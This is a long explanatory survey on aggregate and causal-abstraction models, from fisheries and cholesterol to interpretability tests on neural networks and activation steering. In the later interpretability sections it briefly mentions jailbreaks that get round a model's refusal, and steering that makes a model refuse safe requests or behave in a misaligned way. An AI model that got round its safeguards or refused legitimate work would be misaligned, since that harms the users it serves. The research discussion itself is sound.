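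Weak links between groups are necessary for this to work, but they are not enough. Iwasaki and Bhandari add that each group must have a single slowest process, and that these slowest processes must all be slower than every other process in any group. If one room had such thick partitions that its offices took a week to reach the same temperature, the room averages would never be sufficient for the building.

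The same reasoning shows which interventions leave the averages usable. Running a heater in A1 for ten minutes makes them unreliable for only an hour or two. A heater that runs all day and adds 20 degrees an hour to A1 keeps it about 10 degrees warmer than A2, so estimates of the heat crossing the wall based on the room average will be too high while the heater is on. Propping open a door between the rooms does more lasting damage, because the approximation depends on the rooms being weakly linked.

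### Exact aggregation in ecological models

Iwasa, Andreasen and Levin brought the subject into ecology with *Aggregation in model ecosystems. I. Perfect aggregation* (1987). They gave necessary and sufficient conditions for perfect aggregation, in which the aggregate model moves exactly as the totals in the detailed model do, even when the detailed model is nonlinear. They noted that these conditions are closely related to those for aggregating linear functions in economics. Their examples support grouping variables that are functionally similar or complementary.

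Schaefer's fishery model can illustrate similarity. Suppose a stock consists of two species that compete for the same food, with biomasses B₁ and B₂ and a total of B. Then

- change in B₁ per year = r₁B₁(1 − B/K) − C₁
- change in B₂ per year = r₂B₂(1 − B/K) − C₂.

If r₁ equals r₂, adding the two equations gives Schaefer's original equation for the total, and that equation stays exact whichever species the boats catch. Suppose instead that r₁ is 0.6, r₂ is 0.2 and K is 1 million tonnes. A stock of 500,000 tonnes split evenly between the species grows by 100,000 tonnes a year. If boats have concentrated on the faster-growing species and left 100,000 tonnes of it and 400,000 tonnes of the other, the same total grows by only 70,000 tonnes a year, so a quota of 100,000 tonnes that was sustainable with the even split now shrinks the stock.

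Auger, Bravo de la Parra and colleagues (2008) write in *Aggregation of Variables and Applications to Population Dynamics* that perfect aggregation is rarely possible because its conditions are very strict. They therefore use approximate methods, which, like Ando and Simon's, rely on some processes being much faster than others. One of their examples shows how a small approximation error can change a model's behaviour completely.

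In this example, prey move quickly between an open patch, where predators hunt them, and a refuge. Births and deaths are much slower. The obvious simplification is to assume that a fixed share of the prey is always in the open and to track only the total numbers of prey and predators. This produces the Lotka–Volterra equations, in which the two populations rise and fall forever in cycles of constant size.

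In the full model, however, the cycles gradually die out. When predators are numerous, they eat exposed prey faster than others can arrive from the refuge, so the exposed share falls slightly below its usual value and the predators grow a little more slowly. The two-variable model ignores this small change, and even a small error alters the behavior of Lotka–Volterra cycles. When Auger and colleagues added a correction for it, the two-variable model followed the full one much more closely. As with the one-variable lake model, the remedy was a better equation for the same variables.

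### Why "set total cholesterol to 200" is ambiguous

So far the aggregate has described the state of a system. It can also describe the intervention, but then an instruction about a total may not specify what to do to its parts.

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines describe a hypothetical case in which researchers observe that people with high total cholesterol have more heart disease, and recommend diets that lower cholesterol. But one kind of cholesterol, LDL, causes heart disease, while another, HDL, prevents it. Diets differ in how much they lower each kind, so experiments with them give conflicting results.

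The following numbers are invented. Suppose that total cholesterol is LDL plus HDL, and that a person's risk of heart disease, in per cent, is (LDL − HDL)/10. In the population, LDL is always three times HDL, so the risk is exactly one twentieth of the total. Someone with a total of 240 has a risk of 12%, and the rule predicts that lowering the total to 200 will reduce the risk to 10%.

| How the total falls from 240 to 200 | LDL | HDL | Risk |
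|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds fall by a sixth | 150 | 50 | 10% |
| Only LDL falls | 140 | 60 | 8% |
| Only HDL falls | 180 | 20 | 16% |

"Set total cholesterol to 200" could mean any of these, and the last one makes the patient worse off. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous and recommend reporting the whole range of possible effects or admitting that the effect is unknown. A randomised trial does not remove the ambiguity. If every treated patient takes the same drug, the trial will produce one clear answer, but the results won't show that a different drug could reach the same total and have the opposite effect.

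Data can sometimes reveal the problem. In Spirtes and Scheines's hypothetical figures, HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either high or low, and the total is "medium" when exactly one of them is high. The chance of heart disease is then 10% if the high one is HDL and 80% if it is LDL. High HDL also makes another disease more likely. Their figures imply that among people with a medium total, 36% of those with the other disease have heart disease, compared with 77% of those without it. The other disease does not affect the heart, and helps to predict heart disease only because it carries information about HDL that the total leaves out.

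Spirtes and Scheines also change the figures so that the risk of heart disease depends only on the total. Researchers who know the total then learn nothing more about heart disease from the other disease, and every way of reaching a medium total has the same effect on heart disease. These ways still differ in their effects on the other disease, so an aggregate can be adequate for one outcome and not for another.

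This kind of check works only if the make-up of the total varies, so it would not work in the two-group economy or in the invented population where LDL is always three times HDL.

### Causal abstraction

Rubenstein and colleagues turned these ideas into a general definition in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017). They begin with a detailed causal model of variables X, a high-level model of variables Y, and a set of interventions on the detailed model. Two maps connect the models. One, τ, converts each micro-state into a macro-state. The other, ω, converts each micro-intervention into a macro-intervention. The high-level model is an "exact transformation" of the detailed one if, for every intervention i in the set,

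distribution of τ(X) after i = distribution of Y after ω(i).

Intervening on the parts and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then intervening on the summary. The map ω must also cover every intervention in the high-level model and preserve order. If one micro-intervention fixes everything another does and more, their high-level counterparts must be related in the same way.

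In the cholesterol example, τ adds LDL and HDL into a total, T, and leaves the disease variable unchanged. If the allowed interventions are diets that keep LDL at three times HDL, a high-level model with a risk of T/20 percent is exact. If they are drugs that change only LDL and leave HDL at 60, the exact formula is (T − 120)/10 percent. If both kinds are allowed, ω maps a diet and a drug to the same intervention, "set T to 200". No formula based on T alone can then be exact, because the risk is 10% under the diet and 8% under the drug.

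The chemistry of the body is the same in all three cases, so whether total cholesterol is a valid summary depends on which interventions are being considered. Geweke likewise requires an aggregator to be structural with respect to a particular policy. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* goes further, stating that "there is no such thing as a 'correct' model", only models that are or are not consistent with one another.

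Beckers and Halpern thought this definition was too permissive. In *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018), they constructed two unrelated models, each an exact transformation of the other. This can happen because the definition compares probabilities, which can match by coincidence.

Suppose, for example, that people with a certain gene recover only if they take a drug, and people without the gene recover only if they don't take it. If half the population has the gene, the recovery rate is 50% with or without the drug, so a high-level model in which the drug does nothing passes the test perfectly. If 80% have the gene, the recovery rate is 80% with the drug and 20% without it, and the same model is badly wrong.

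Beckers and Halpern therefore proposed a stricter standard, the uniform transformation. For every distribution of the background factors in the detailed model, such as the share of people with the gene, some distribution of the high-level background factors must make the two models agree. The model with the useless drug fails this test, because no choice of background factors can give the drug an effect. They also defined a series of stronger standards in which the map between states determines the map between interventions, so a modeller cannot choose the second map to hide a mismatch. Under the strongest, the high-level model must give the right result for every intervention that can be stated in its terms.

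Few real summaries are exact even for a short list of interventions. Beckers and Halpern, working with Eberhardt, then defined approximate versions in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019), which measure how far apart the two routes end up. To use the measure, someone has to choose how to combine errors from different interventions. For the three ways of reaching a total of 200, the formula T/20 is wrong by 0, 2 and 6 percentage points, so the combined error is 6 points if we take the worst case and 2.7 if we take the average. A doctor who knows that hardly anyone would prescribe a drug that lowers only HDL might reasonably give that case little weight.

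Researchers also use the definition to test explanations of neural networks with interchange interventions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the definition as a theoretical foundation for that work.

### When the environment changes too

An exact transformation has to hold for only one distribution of the background factors, which computer scientists call an environment. A uniform transformation has to hold for every environment, and checking that from data would require observations from infinitely many. Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras propose a standard between the two in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2026). A modeller specifies the relevant environments and interventions, and the abstraction has to hold for every combination of an environment and an intervention.

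Their method, DiRoCA, learns a map τ from data collected in a single environment. It works as follows:

1. It estimates the background factors behind each observation, as the part that the causal equations leave unexplained.
2. It considers all environments within a chosen distance, or radius, of the observed one. The distance measures how far one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other.
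3. It searches for the environment in that range where the current map has the largest error, averaged over the interventions.
4. It adjusts the map to reduce that error, and repeats the last two steps until the map stops improving.

A radius of zero corresponds to an exact transformation, and an unlimited radius approaches a uniform transformation. Felekis and colleagues prove an upper bound on the worst error within the radius. The bound increases with the size of the map's coefficients, because large coefficients amplify any shift in the background factors. This is a reason to avoid summaries that depend on large weights cancelling out.

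In their main experiment, they trained maps on clean data and then added random noise to a growing share of the test data. In two simulations with linear equations, an ordinary method that ignored changes in the environment was slightly more accurate than the robust method while the noisy share was small. As that share grew, the ordinary method's error rose quickly and the robust method became more accurate. The next table gives average errors when all the test data were noisy, for measurements from battery manufacturing and for coloured images of handwritten digits. The two columns use different scales.

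| Method | Battery data | Digit images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary method (radius of zero) | 320 | 22,201 |
| Least-squares fit, noisy version | 3,331 | 471 |
| Robust method, radius from theory | 297 | 215 |
| Robust method, best radius | 268 | 48 |

The advantage is large for the images, but for the batteries it is small compared with the standard deviations of the results, which were about half the size of the errors. The last row also overstates the performance a user could expect, because it uses the radius that performed best in each setting, which a user would not know in advance.

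Felekis and colleagues derive the theoretical radius from the sample size, so that the range probably includes the environment that produced the data. This allows for sampling error but has a more basic limitation, because it doesn't account for how far a future policy or accident might move the environment. Chang and colleagues had the same problem when they widened their forecast intervals.

Robustness to new environments did not always extend to new mechanisms. In a linear simulation of lung cancer diagnosis, Felekis and colleagues replaced the equations behind the test data with nonlinear ones. The ordinary method's error was 339, while the robust method's was 500 with the theoretical radius and 327 even with the best radius. When they rotated the digit images by 30 degrees, the robust method did far better than its rivals, but with the theoretical radius its error was still about as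 large as the quantities being predicted. The method learns only linear maps and requires the modeller to know the causal structure and which low-level interventions correspond to which high-level ones.

### The condition behind each kind of failure

These definitions help to separate the four ways in which aggregate models fail.

A change in composition violates closure, as in the two-group economy. There, ω also gives transfers with different effects the same label, "add 100 to income". A finer division helps because it gives each of these transfers its own label.

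Closure may survive when the parts change their behaviour. In Lucas's Phillips curve example, an equation of the same form describes total output before and after a change of policy, but with different coefficients. The mistake is to assume that the intervention belongs to the set for which the model has been checked. The old equation covers changes in inflation under one policy rule, and a new rule is a different intervention, even if it produces the same inflation rate this year.

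A system that leaves its usual range violates the condition on environments. The one-variable lake model is closed at every phosphorus level, but the analyst had checked the straight line against only a narrow range of inflows.

A misleading index is a fault in τ, the map from micro-states to the aggregate. A model of cod biomass may be closed and correct for every relevant quota, but a fisheries agency that estimates biomass from trawlers' catch rates is using a different map from the one the model assumes. It can therefore enter the wrong biomass into the model.

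## Testing high-level descriptions of neural networks, 2021 to 2026

A neural network is a calculation with many fixed settings, called weights. Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has about eight billion. When someone types in a sum, the model turns the text into lists of numbers and passes them through one layer of arithmetic after another to produce a score for every possible next piece of text. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with each input.

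"It adds the digits, then carries the one" is an aggregate model of a neural network's calculation. Researchers who propose such a model have a big advantage over economists and fisheries scientists. As *Causal Abstraction* points out, they can measure and change every part of a network exactly, which nobody can do with an economy. They can also rerun the network on the same input as often as they like. But they still don't know which summary of the network's parts is right.

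### Algorithms, concepts and character

A description of an algorithm lists steps and the quantities that pass between them, so it makes definite predictions about interventions. If Llama computes a carry when it adds 27 and 64, changing that carry from one to zero should change the answer from 91 to 81.

Other descriptions concern a single concept, such as "these activations represent that the statement is false". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets three conditions for such a claim: the activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in the task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. The second condition is the hardest to check, because a network's activations contain a lot of information that it doesn't use to produce its answer.

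"The model wants approval" describes a goal or a character. It is meant to cover many tasks and doesn't specify any steps or activations. To test it by intervening inside the network, a researcher would first have to make it more precise, perhaps by defining one variable for what the user would like to hear and a rule for how the answer depends on it. Researchers have mostly tested algorithms and single concepts, where the variables are easier to state.

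### Top down or bottom up

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network by working out which parts do what. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that this is the wrong place to start. He compared networks to the weather, another complex system, which meteorologists forecast without following every molecule. He favours a top-down approach that studies patterns of activity across many neurons (the units of a network) and uses them to control the network's behaviour.

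One of his arguments is that the size of advanced models makes them hard to summarize. Their weights fill terabytes, and a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could capture what such a model does, engineers could presumably have built a far smaller model. A short explanation will also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

Hendrycks also thinks the field has a poor record. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network's decision, barely changed when researchers replaced whole layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried a different set of texts. Google DeepMind cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as a small number of active features, after the autoencoders did worse than a simple baseline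 at detecting harmful intent.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue for explaining neural networks by studying their internal workings. They reason that a network that handles new inputs well must have learned some regularity in its training data, and that short explanations can express regularities. They also argue that an explanation should match the network's activations at its intermediate steps, as well as its outputs, because two different algorithms can agree on every output that anyone has checked. They acknowledge that their programme depends on the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms networks learn.

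The size argument is convincing against a short explanation of everything a model does, but much less convincing against a short explanation of how it adds two numbers. The point about unusual cases applies at least as strongly to top-down summaries. Researchers exposed the flaws in saliency maps by changing the network's internals and checking whether the maps changed too, which is the kind of test that advocates of the mechanistic approach want.

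The two sides are also closer than the argument suggests, since many mechanistic researchers already work with patterns that span many neurons. They still disagree about whether a description that predicts and controls behaviour is good enough. Haavelmo's driver could rely on the relation between throttle and speed only while the engine stayed the same.

### Swapping activations

The main test of a proposed algorithm is the interchange intervention, which replaces an activation in one run of a network with the activation from a run on another input. Stanford AI Lab explains it with a small network that correctly adds three numbers. A researcher suspects that the network first adds the first two numbers, keeps the third separately, and then combines them. The test has four steps:

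1. Write the suspected algorithm down: S = first + second, then total = S + third.
2. Choose the activations that are supposed to hold S.
3. Run the network on 1, 3, 5 and on 4, 5, 6. The algorithm gives S = 4 and a total of 9 for the first input, and S = 9 and a total of 15 for the second.
4. Run the first input again, but with the chosen activations copied from the second. In the algorithm, the same swap gives 9 + 5 = 14, so the network should output 14.

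Other possibilities lead to different outputs, even though every one of these networks adds correctly when left alone:

| What the copied activations really hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| The sum of the first two numbers | 14 |
| The sum of the last two numbers | 12 |
| The first number only | 12 |
| The third number only | 10 |
| The total of all three | 15 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 9 |

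A single swap can't distinguish between all the alternatives, as the two rows with 12 show, so researchers test many pairs of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. When both runs use the same input, the swap changes nothing, and this measure equals the network's ordinary accuracy at the task.

Ordinary accuracy is a poor substitute for the full intervention test. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) audited 50 networks on a digit-image task. Their accuracy on new images like those they were trained on could not show which image features they relied on. In one group of networks, the intended description gave the wrong prediction for 52% of interventions that changed at most two variables.

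A score is also an average, so it can hide failures concentrated in a few kinds of input. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore separate the inputs where a description holds up under swaps from those where it doesn't, then look for what distinguishes the two groups.

### When no single neuron holds the variable

In the addition example, one set of neurons may encode only S, but trained networks rarely separate variables this cleanly. For example, a network might have two neurons, a = S + 2w and b = 2S + w, where w is the third number, and output (a + b)/3. For the inputs 1, 3, 5, a is 14 and b is 13. For 4, 5, 6, a is 21 and b is 24. Replacing only S in the first run with its value from the second should give 9 + 5 = 14. Copying a from the second run into the first gives 11.3, copying b gives 12.7, and copying both gives 15. None of these copies produces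 the expected output, although the network does compute S.

Researchers can fix this by changing coordinates before swapping. S equals (2b − a)/3, and w equals (2a − b)/3. If a researcher sets S to 9, leaves w at 5 and converts back, neurons a and b become 19 and 23, and the output is 14.

Researchers don't usually know the right formulas, so they use distributed alignment search to look for a change of coordinates, or alignment map, that makes the network's output agree with the algorithm's after each swap. Geiger and colleagues report a success on a task where a network has to decide whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. The obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the results. No set of neurons corresponded directly to this algorithm, but it fitted after a simple rotation of the coordinates.

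The test can also give clearly negative results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) copied activations between prompts with different answers and checked whether the output changed to the answer from the copied run. It never did in the first three layers, but at the best layer it did 92 to 98% of the time in all but the smallest models. However, copying all the activations at the point where a network is about to answer also copies the answer, so a high score late in the network is weak evidence about how the network reached it.

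### A map that can do the work itself

The search trains the alignment map to raise the score, so a flexible enough map might succeed whatever the network does. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this can happen. If the map may be any reversible function, however complicated, then any algorithm for a task fits any network perfectly under five assumptions:

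- The possible inputs form a list, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem holds mainly because of the second assumption. If the activations identify the input completely, a complicated map can work out the first two numbers from them, add the numbers itself, and make the sum a new coordinate, even if the network never adds those two together. When a swap changes that coordinate to 9, the map can convert back to whatever activations make the network output 14. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the second and third assumptions can fail, but argue that real networks come close to meeting both.

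They then tested whether a search would find such maps in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, linear maps (effectively rotations) scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, which seemed to show where the network stored its intermediate results. Nonlinear maps scored nearly 100% in every layer, so this difference between layers disappeared. With the most complex map, even an untrained network scored over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

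The same was true of language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a drink to", where the right answer is Anna. The tests used Pythia, a family of models whose developers saved copies throughout training. Only the two largest models tested, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. Untrained models of every size still got a perfect score with nonlinear maps. The largest model began to get the task right after about 3,000 steps of training, but its score with a complex nonlinear map was nearly perfect from the start.

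An untrained network cannot be running an algorithm for a task it cannot do, so these scores measure what the map can do. However, one algorithm, which copied the first object, never scored much above 50% with any map. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but a search may still fail to find it. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear map was too small for this algorithm.

### Replies to the nonlinear result

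A map that has memorised its training examples should fail on new ones. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the score was low. Researchers can therefore rule out many spurious maps by testing on inputs that differ substantially from the training examples. An ordinary held-out test isn't enough, because in the main experiments the maps worked on new examples of the same kind. Running the same search on an untrained network is another easy precaution.

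Many researchers allow only linear maps. The philosophers Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that under loose enough rules, almost any physical object could count as running a given program. Geiger and colleagues discuss this older form of the problem and see the choice of permitted maps as part of what it means to say that a system carries out a computation. They add that nobody had yet found a variable that a pretrained large language model stores in a nonlinear way, although smaller networks do contain some. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) uses only linear maps, partly because they let researchers compare the size of an edit with the changes that ordinary swaps produce.

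Restricting the test to linear maps is reasonable if networks store information linearly, but the test then assumes linear storage and can't confirm it. Sutter and colleagues found that the scores of linear maps rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, as one would want from a good test. They considered this suggestive but could not justify it formally.

### Linear maps can be misleading too

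In November 2026, a team with several of the same members published *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The paper showed that a map, even a linear one, can wrongly join two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output.

Suppose activation g is −1 when the subject of a sentence is a man and +1 when the subject is a woman, and g has no effect on the rest of the network. Activation n determines the verb, which is plural if n is above −0.5 and singular otherwise. Every subject is singular, so n is always −1. A linear map replaces these two activations with their sum, g + n, and their difference, g − n. For a man, the sum is −2 and the difference is 0. For a woman, the sum is 0. Copying the woman's sum into the man's run while keeping his difference at 0 sets both g and n to 0. Because n is now above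 −0.5, the verb becomes plural. The swap makes gender appear to control whether the verb is plural, even though g has no effect on the verb in the original network.

Sutter and colleagues found a map of this kind in a Pythia model with a billion weights. That description is implausible, so their other example is more worrying. An established benchmark includes the hypothesis that language models add two-digit numbers by computing a carry, but researchers using rotations had failed to find the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. With a slightly more flexible linear map, Sutter and colleagues found a variable that passed the swap test with high accuracy.

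The map used a two-dimensional plane in the space of activations. One direction in the plane separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a perpendicular direction moved the answer up or down by ten. When Sutter and colleagues deleted the plane, Llama's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with about 99.1% when they deleted random planes. They could also use the carry to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would not do.

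This is good evidence that Llama does not use the variable to add, but it isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part. It also doesn't rule out a carry elsewhere in Llama. But someone who relied on the score alone would have accepted "it adds the digits, then carries" because of a plane that Llama hardly needs for addition.

The deletion test shows whether a variable is necessary, while a swap shows whether changing it is enough to change the output. A description of a mechanism should pass both tests. However, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where in the network each variable is.

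### What each kind of evidence can support

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, think many disputed findings come from using one kind of evidence to support a claim that needs another kind. They illustrate this with a model that refuses harmful requests and with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around the refusal.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
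|---|---|---|
| Observation: some activations predict whether the model refuses | Refusal can be read from this layer | This layer produces the refusal |
| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often it refuses | The change has this effect under the tested conditions | This is the mechanism of refusal, or the change will work on new jailbreaks |
| Counterfactual: for one jailbreak that succeeded, a particular change would have made the model refuse | A claim about that one run | A claim about other prompts |

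A swap score belongs in the second row because it is the average effect of specified interventions on specified inputs. Researchers claim more than the score supports when they call a group of neurons "the" mechanism. Joshi and colleagues list similar overstatements for other methods. For example, a written description that predicts when a feature is active doesn't establish that the feature causes anything.

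They consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable without carefully controlled data. That seems too pessimistic for some simple cases, since a researcher can rerun the same prompt with the proposed change and look at the result. Their demand for controlled data makes sense for the harder problem of knowing whether the change altered only the intended concept.

### How much to trust a score

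Suppose the network and the algorithm agree after 930 of 1,000 random swaps. A standard formula puts the error in such a score, with 95% confidence, at no more than

√(ln 40 / 2n),

where n is the number of swaps. For 1,000 swaps this is 4.3 percentage points, so the true score could be anywhere from 88.7% to 97.3%, and the researcher can't yet claim 90%. The formula also assumes that the researcher fixed the number of swaps in advance. Someone who checks the result repeatedly and stops when it looks good will overstate the score.

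*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) offers error bounds that remain valid however often a researcher checks the results. The bounds also allow the researcher to concentrate on swaps that are likely to fail, as long as the final average gives each swap its original weight. The researcher must first state which inputs and interventions the score is supposed to cover.

Asiaee's experiments show how much that choice matters. He trained a network with two hidden layers of 512 units to recognise handwritten digits, and built simpler versions that kept only some of the units in the second layer. He then copied the values of randomly chosen units from the run on one image to the run on another, made the matching change in the simpler version, and recorded how often the two networks gave the same answer.

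| Simplified version | Score if each unit has a 10% chance of being swapped | Score if the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the 256 units that vary most | 99.0% | 68.9% |
| Merges the units into 256 | 98.4% | 55.9% |
| Keeps 256 units at random | 95.4% | 52.1% |
| Keeps the 64 units that vary most | 63.3% | 36.4% |

Several versions could be certified as at least 90% accurate under mild swaps, the best of them after only 64 tests, but none could under heavy swaps. The networks are the same in both columns, so an accuracy figure such as 99% means little unless the researcher also reports the interventions. Similarly, the formula for total cholesterol was exact for some diets but wrong for some drugs.

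Asiaee is clear that his method certifies only the estimate. A parasite feature with a high score would earn a certificate too.

### States outside the test

An interchange intervention copies activations that the network has produced for some input. *Causal Abstraction* defines the alignment only for these activations, so the score does not cover any others.

Suppose that neurons in the network with a = S + 2w and b = 2S + w can't go above 50. If every test uses numbers from 0 to 9, S is never above 18 and neither neuron exceeds 45, so every swap will give the right answer and the score will be 100%. But for the inputs 10, 20 and 5, neuron b should be at 65 and stops at 50, so the network outputs 30 instead of 35. No number of swaps between the old inputs would have revealed this, just as no measurements from the clear lake's stable years could show where recycling would rise.

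A wrong description can also pass if two variables always change together in the tests. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, an online post, considers a model with two inputs that are always equal, only one of which affects the output. A description that credits the wrong input passes the formal test but makes false predictions when the inputs differ. One reader replied that such a description is acceptable if it comes with the condition that the inputs are equal. The author agreed that the condition would make the predictions correct, but not that the description would then explain how the model works. With the condition, users would at least know when to stop relying on the description. The 50% spending rule for the two-group economy came with no such condition.

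Swaps can also accidentally put a network into an unusual state, because each copied piece comes from a real run but the combination may not occur in any. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common methods, including distributed alignment search, produced activations unlike natural ones. Some of these differences are harmless because they don't affect the rest of the network. Others can activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use for those inputs, in which case a successful swap shows only what the network can be made to do.

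The range of the tests matters most to people who want to use a description to control a model. Steering adds a chosen direction to a network's activations at any strength the user picks, so it can push them much further than the tests did by swapping activations between ordinary inputs.

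## Changing a network through its description: steering, editing and removal, 2023 to 2026

A description of part of a network implies what should happen when someone changes that part. If a direction in the activations represents formality, pushing the activations along it should make the model's replies more formal without changing their other qualities. If one layer stores the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, that layer should be the best place to edit that fact. Researchers have tested such predictions by steering models, editing their weights and deleting parts of them.

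### How steering works

To steer a model towards formality, a researcher can record its activations at one layer while it processes formal replies, and again while it processes informal ones. The average for the formal replies minus the average for the informal ones is the steering vector, v. When the model later answers a question, the researcher replaces the activations h at that layer with

h + αv,

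where α is the strength of the push. In a layer with only two activations, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 0) would give v = (2, 1), and steering at a strength of 0.5 would add 1 to the first activation and 0.5 to the second. Other methods find v by training, or take it from a feature of a sparse autoencoder. The model's weights do not change.

The description behind v predicts the direction of the effect but not how strongly to apply v, so researchers have to find the right strength by experiment. A good test measures the target behaviour, other behaviours and the model's general ability.

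### Why a strong push breaks the model

Training fits a network's later layers to the activations its earlier layers produce. *Why Steering Works* (2026) treats these natural activations as lying close to a surface within a much larger space of possible activations. A small steering push keeps the activations near that surface, but a large one moves them to states the network never reaches by itself, where training has done nothing to ensure sensible output.

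Suppose, to simplify, that natural activations lie on a circle of radius 1 and that steering moves a point along the tangent. A push of length α leaves the point √(1 + α²) − 1 away from the circle. This distance is 0.005 for α = 0.1, but 0.41 for α = 1 and 2.16 for α = 3. A researcher who had tried only weak steering would have little warning of the damage from strong steering.

A model's output can quickly become incoherent as steering gets stronger. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports tests on Qwen3.5-27B, a language model from Alibaba. All 313 of its replies were coherent at a steering strength of 1, but only 63 were at a strength of 3, and only 4 at a strength of 5.

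Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) varied the strength of 29 features in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model's score on a test of general knowledge changed little for any of the features, but it dropped sharply at more extreme strengths. Developers can therefore find a safe range by measurement, although they can't tell from a feature's label where it ends.

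### Steering that works only on average

Early studies mostly reported the average effect of a steering vector, but Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on individual inputs in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They used two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, and 40 datasets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and opinions. For each dataset, they computed a vector from 40% of the questions and tested it on another 50%. They applied the vector at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5 and measured the model's score for the target answer minus its score for the alternative. The slope of this difference against strength shows how well steering works on a question.

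The slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, steering moved the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. Suppose a vector raises the target answer's lead by 3 points on half of the questions and lowers it by 1 on the rest. The average gain of 1 point looks like a success, but someone whose questions all resemble the second half will see the lead fall by 1 point. Like the 50% spending rule, the average holds only for the mix of cases it was computed from.

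Some of the variation was unrelated to the intended trait. Tan and colleagues had randomised whether the target answer was A or B, but some vectors worked better when it was A and others when it was B. So a vector labelled with a trait may partly represent a preference for a letter.

When Tan and colleagues added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, the vectors mostly still worked, though less well on average. They carried over best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the new instructions. This is a drawback because people usually steer a model to get behaviour it doesn't normally show.

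### Unintended effects

Anthropic's evaluation also measured effects that the features' labels did not suggest. One feature was active in discussions of gender bias. Turning it up from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views changed the model's answers about immigration by 21.6%, compared with 3.9% for a feature specifically about immigration.

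A feature's label summarises the texts in which the feature is active. Anthropic points out that this summary need not match the feature's effect on what the model writes. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering features in Phi-3 Mini made the model refuse more safe requests and do worse on tests of factual recall and reasoning.

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) have since mapped these side effects in a much larger study, *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and the disclosure of uncertainty, and steered three models towards each behaviour that they could reliably change, about 50 per model. Another model rated every reply, about 128,000 from each of the three, for all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale.

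Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a side effect that chance could not easily explain. The typical side effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for pushes in random directions. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Steering tended to make replies either more elaborate or terser, which changed many other ratings at once.

The names of the behaviours barely helped predict the side effects of steering. Ong and colleagues ranked the likely effects by how similar the behaviours' written definitions were, and this ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 to 0.10 with the actual one. Similarity between the steering vectors was a slightly better predictor, but explained at most 23% of the variation.

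One reason similarity does not reliably predict side effects is that similarity is symmetric and side effects often are not. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more, while steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had opposite signs. Any measure of similarity gives the same prediction in both directions, so it must be wrong about one direction in each of these pairs.

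Ong and colleagues built a better forecast from between 1,288 and 2,039 ordinary, unsteered replies per model. From these they estimated a table of numbers, W, that converts a change at the steering layer into the likely change a few layers later. They also trained a detector, rⱼ, that recognises behaviour j from the later activations. The forecast for steering towards behaviour i is

predicted change in behaviour j = rⱼ · (Wvᵢ).

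Swapping i and j can change the forecast. Among the 10% of effects forecast to be largest, the predicted direction was correct in 68 to 78% of cases, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common direction.

The forecast is useful for deciding what to check before using a steering vector, but it can't replace those checks. It doesn't give the size of an effect, and its rankings correlated with the measured ones at only 0.27 to 0.39. Two halves of the measurements agreed at about 0.8 to 0.9, so most of the gap is not due to noise.

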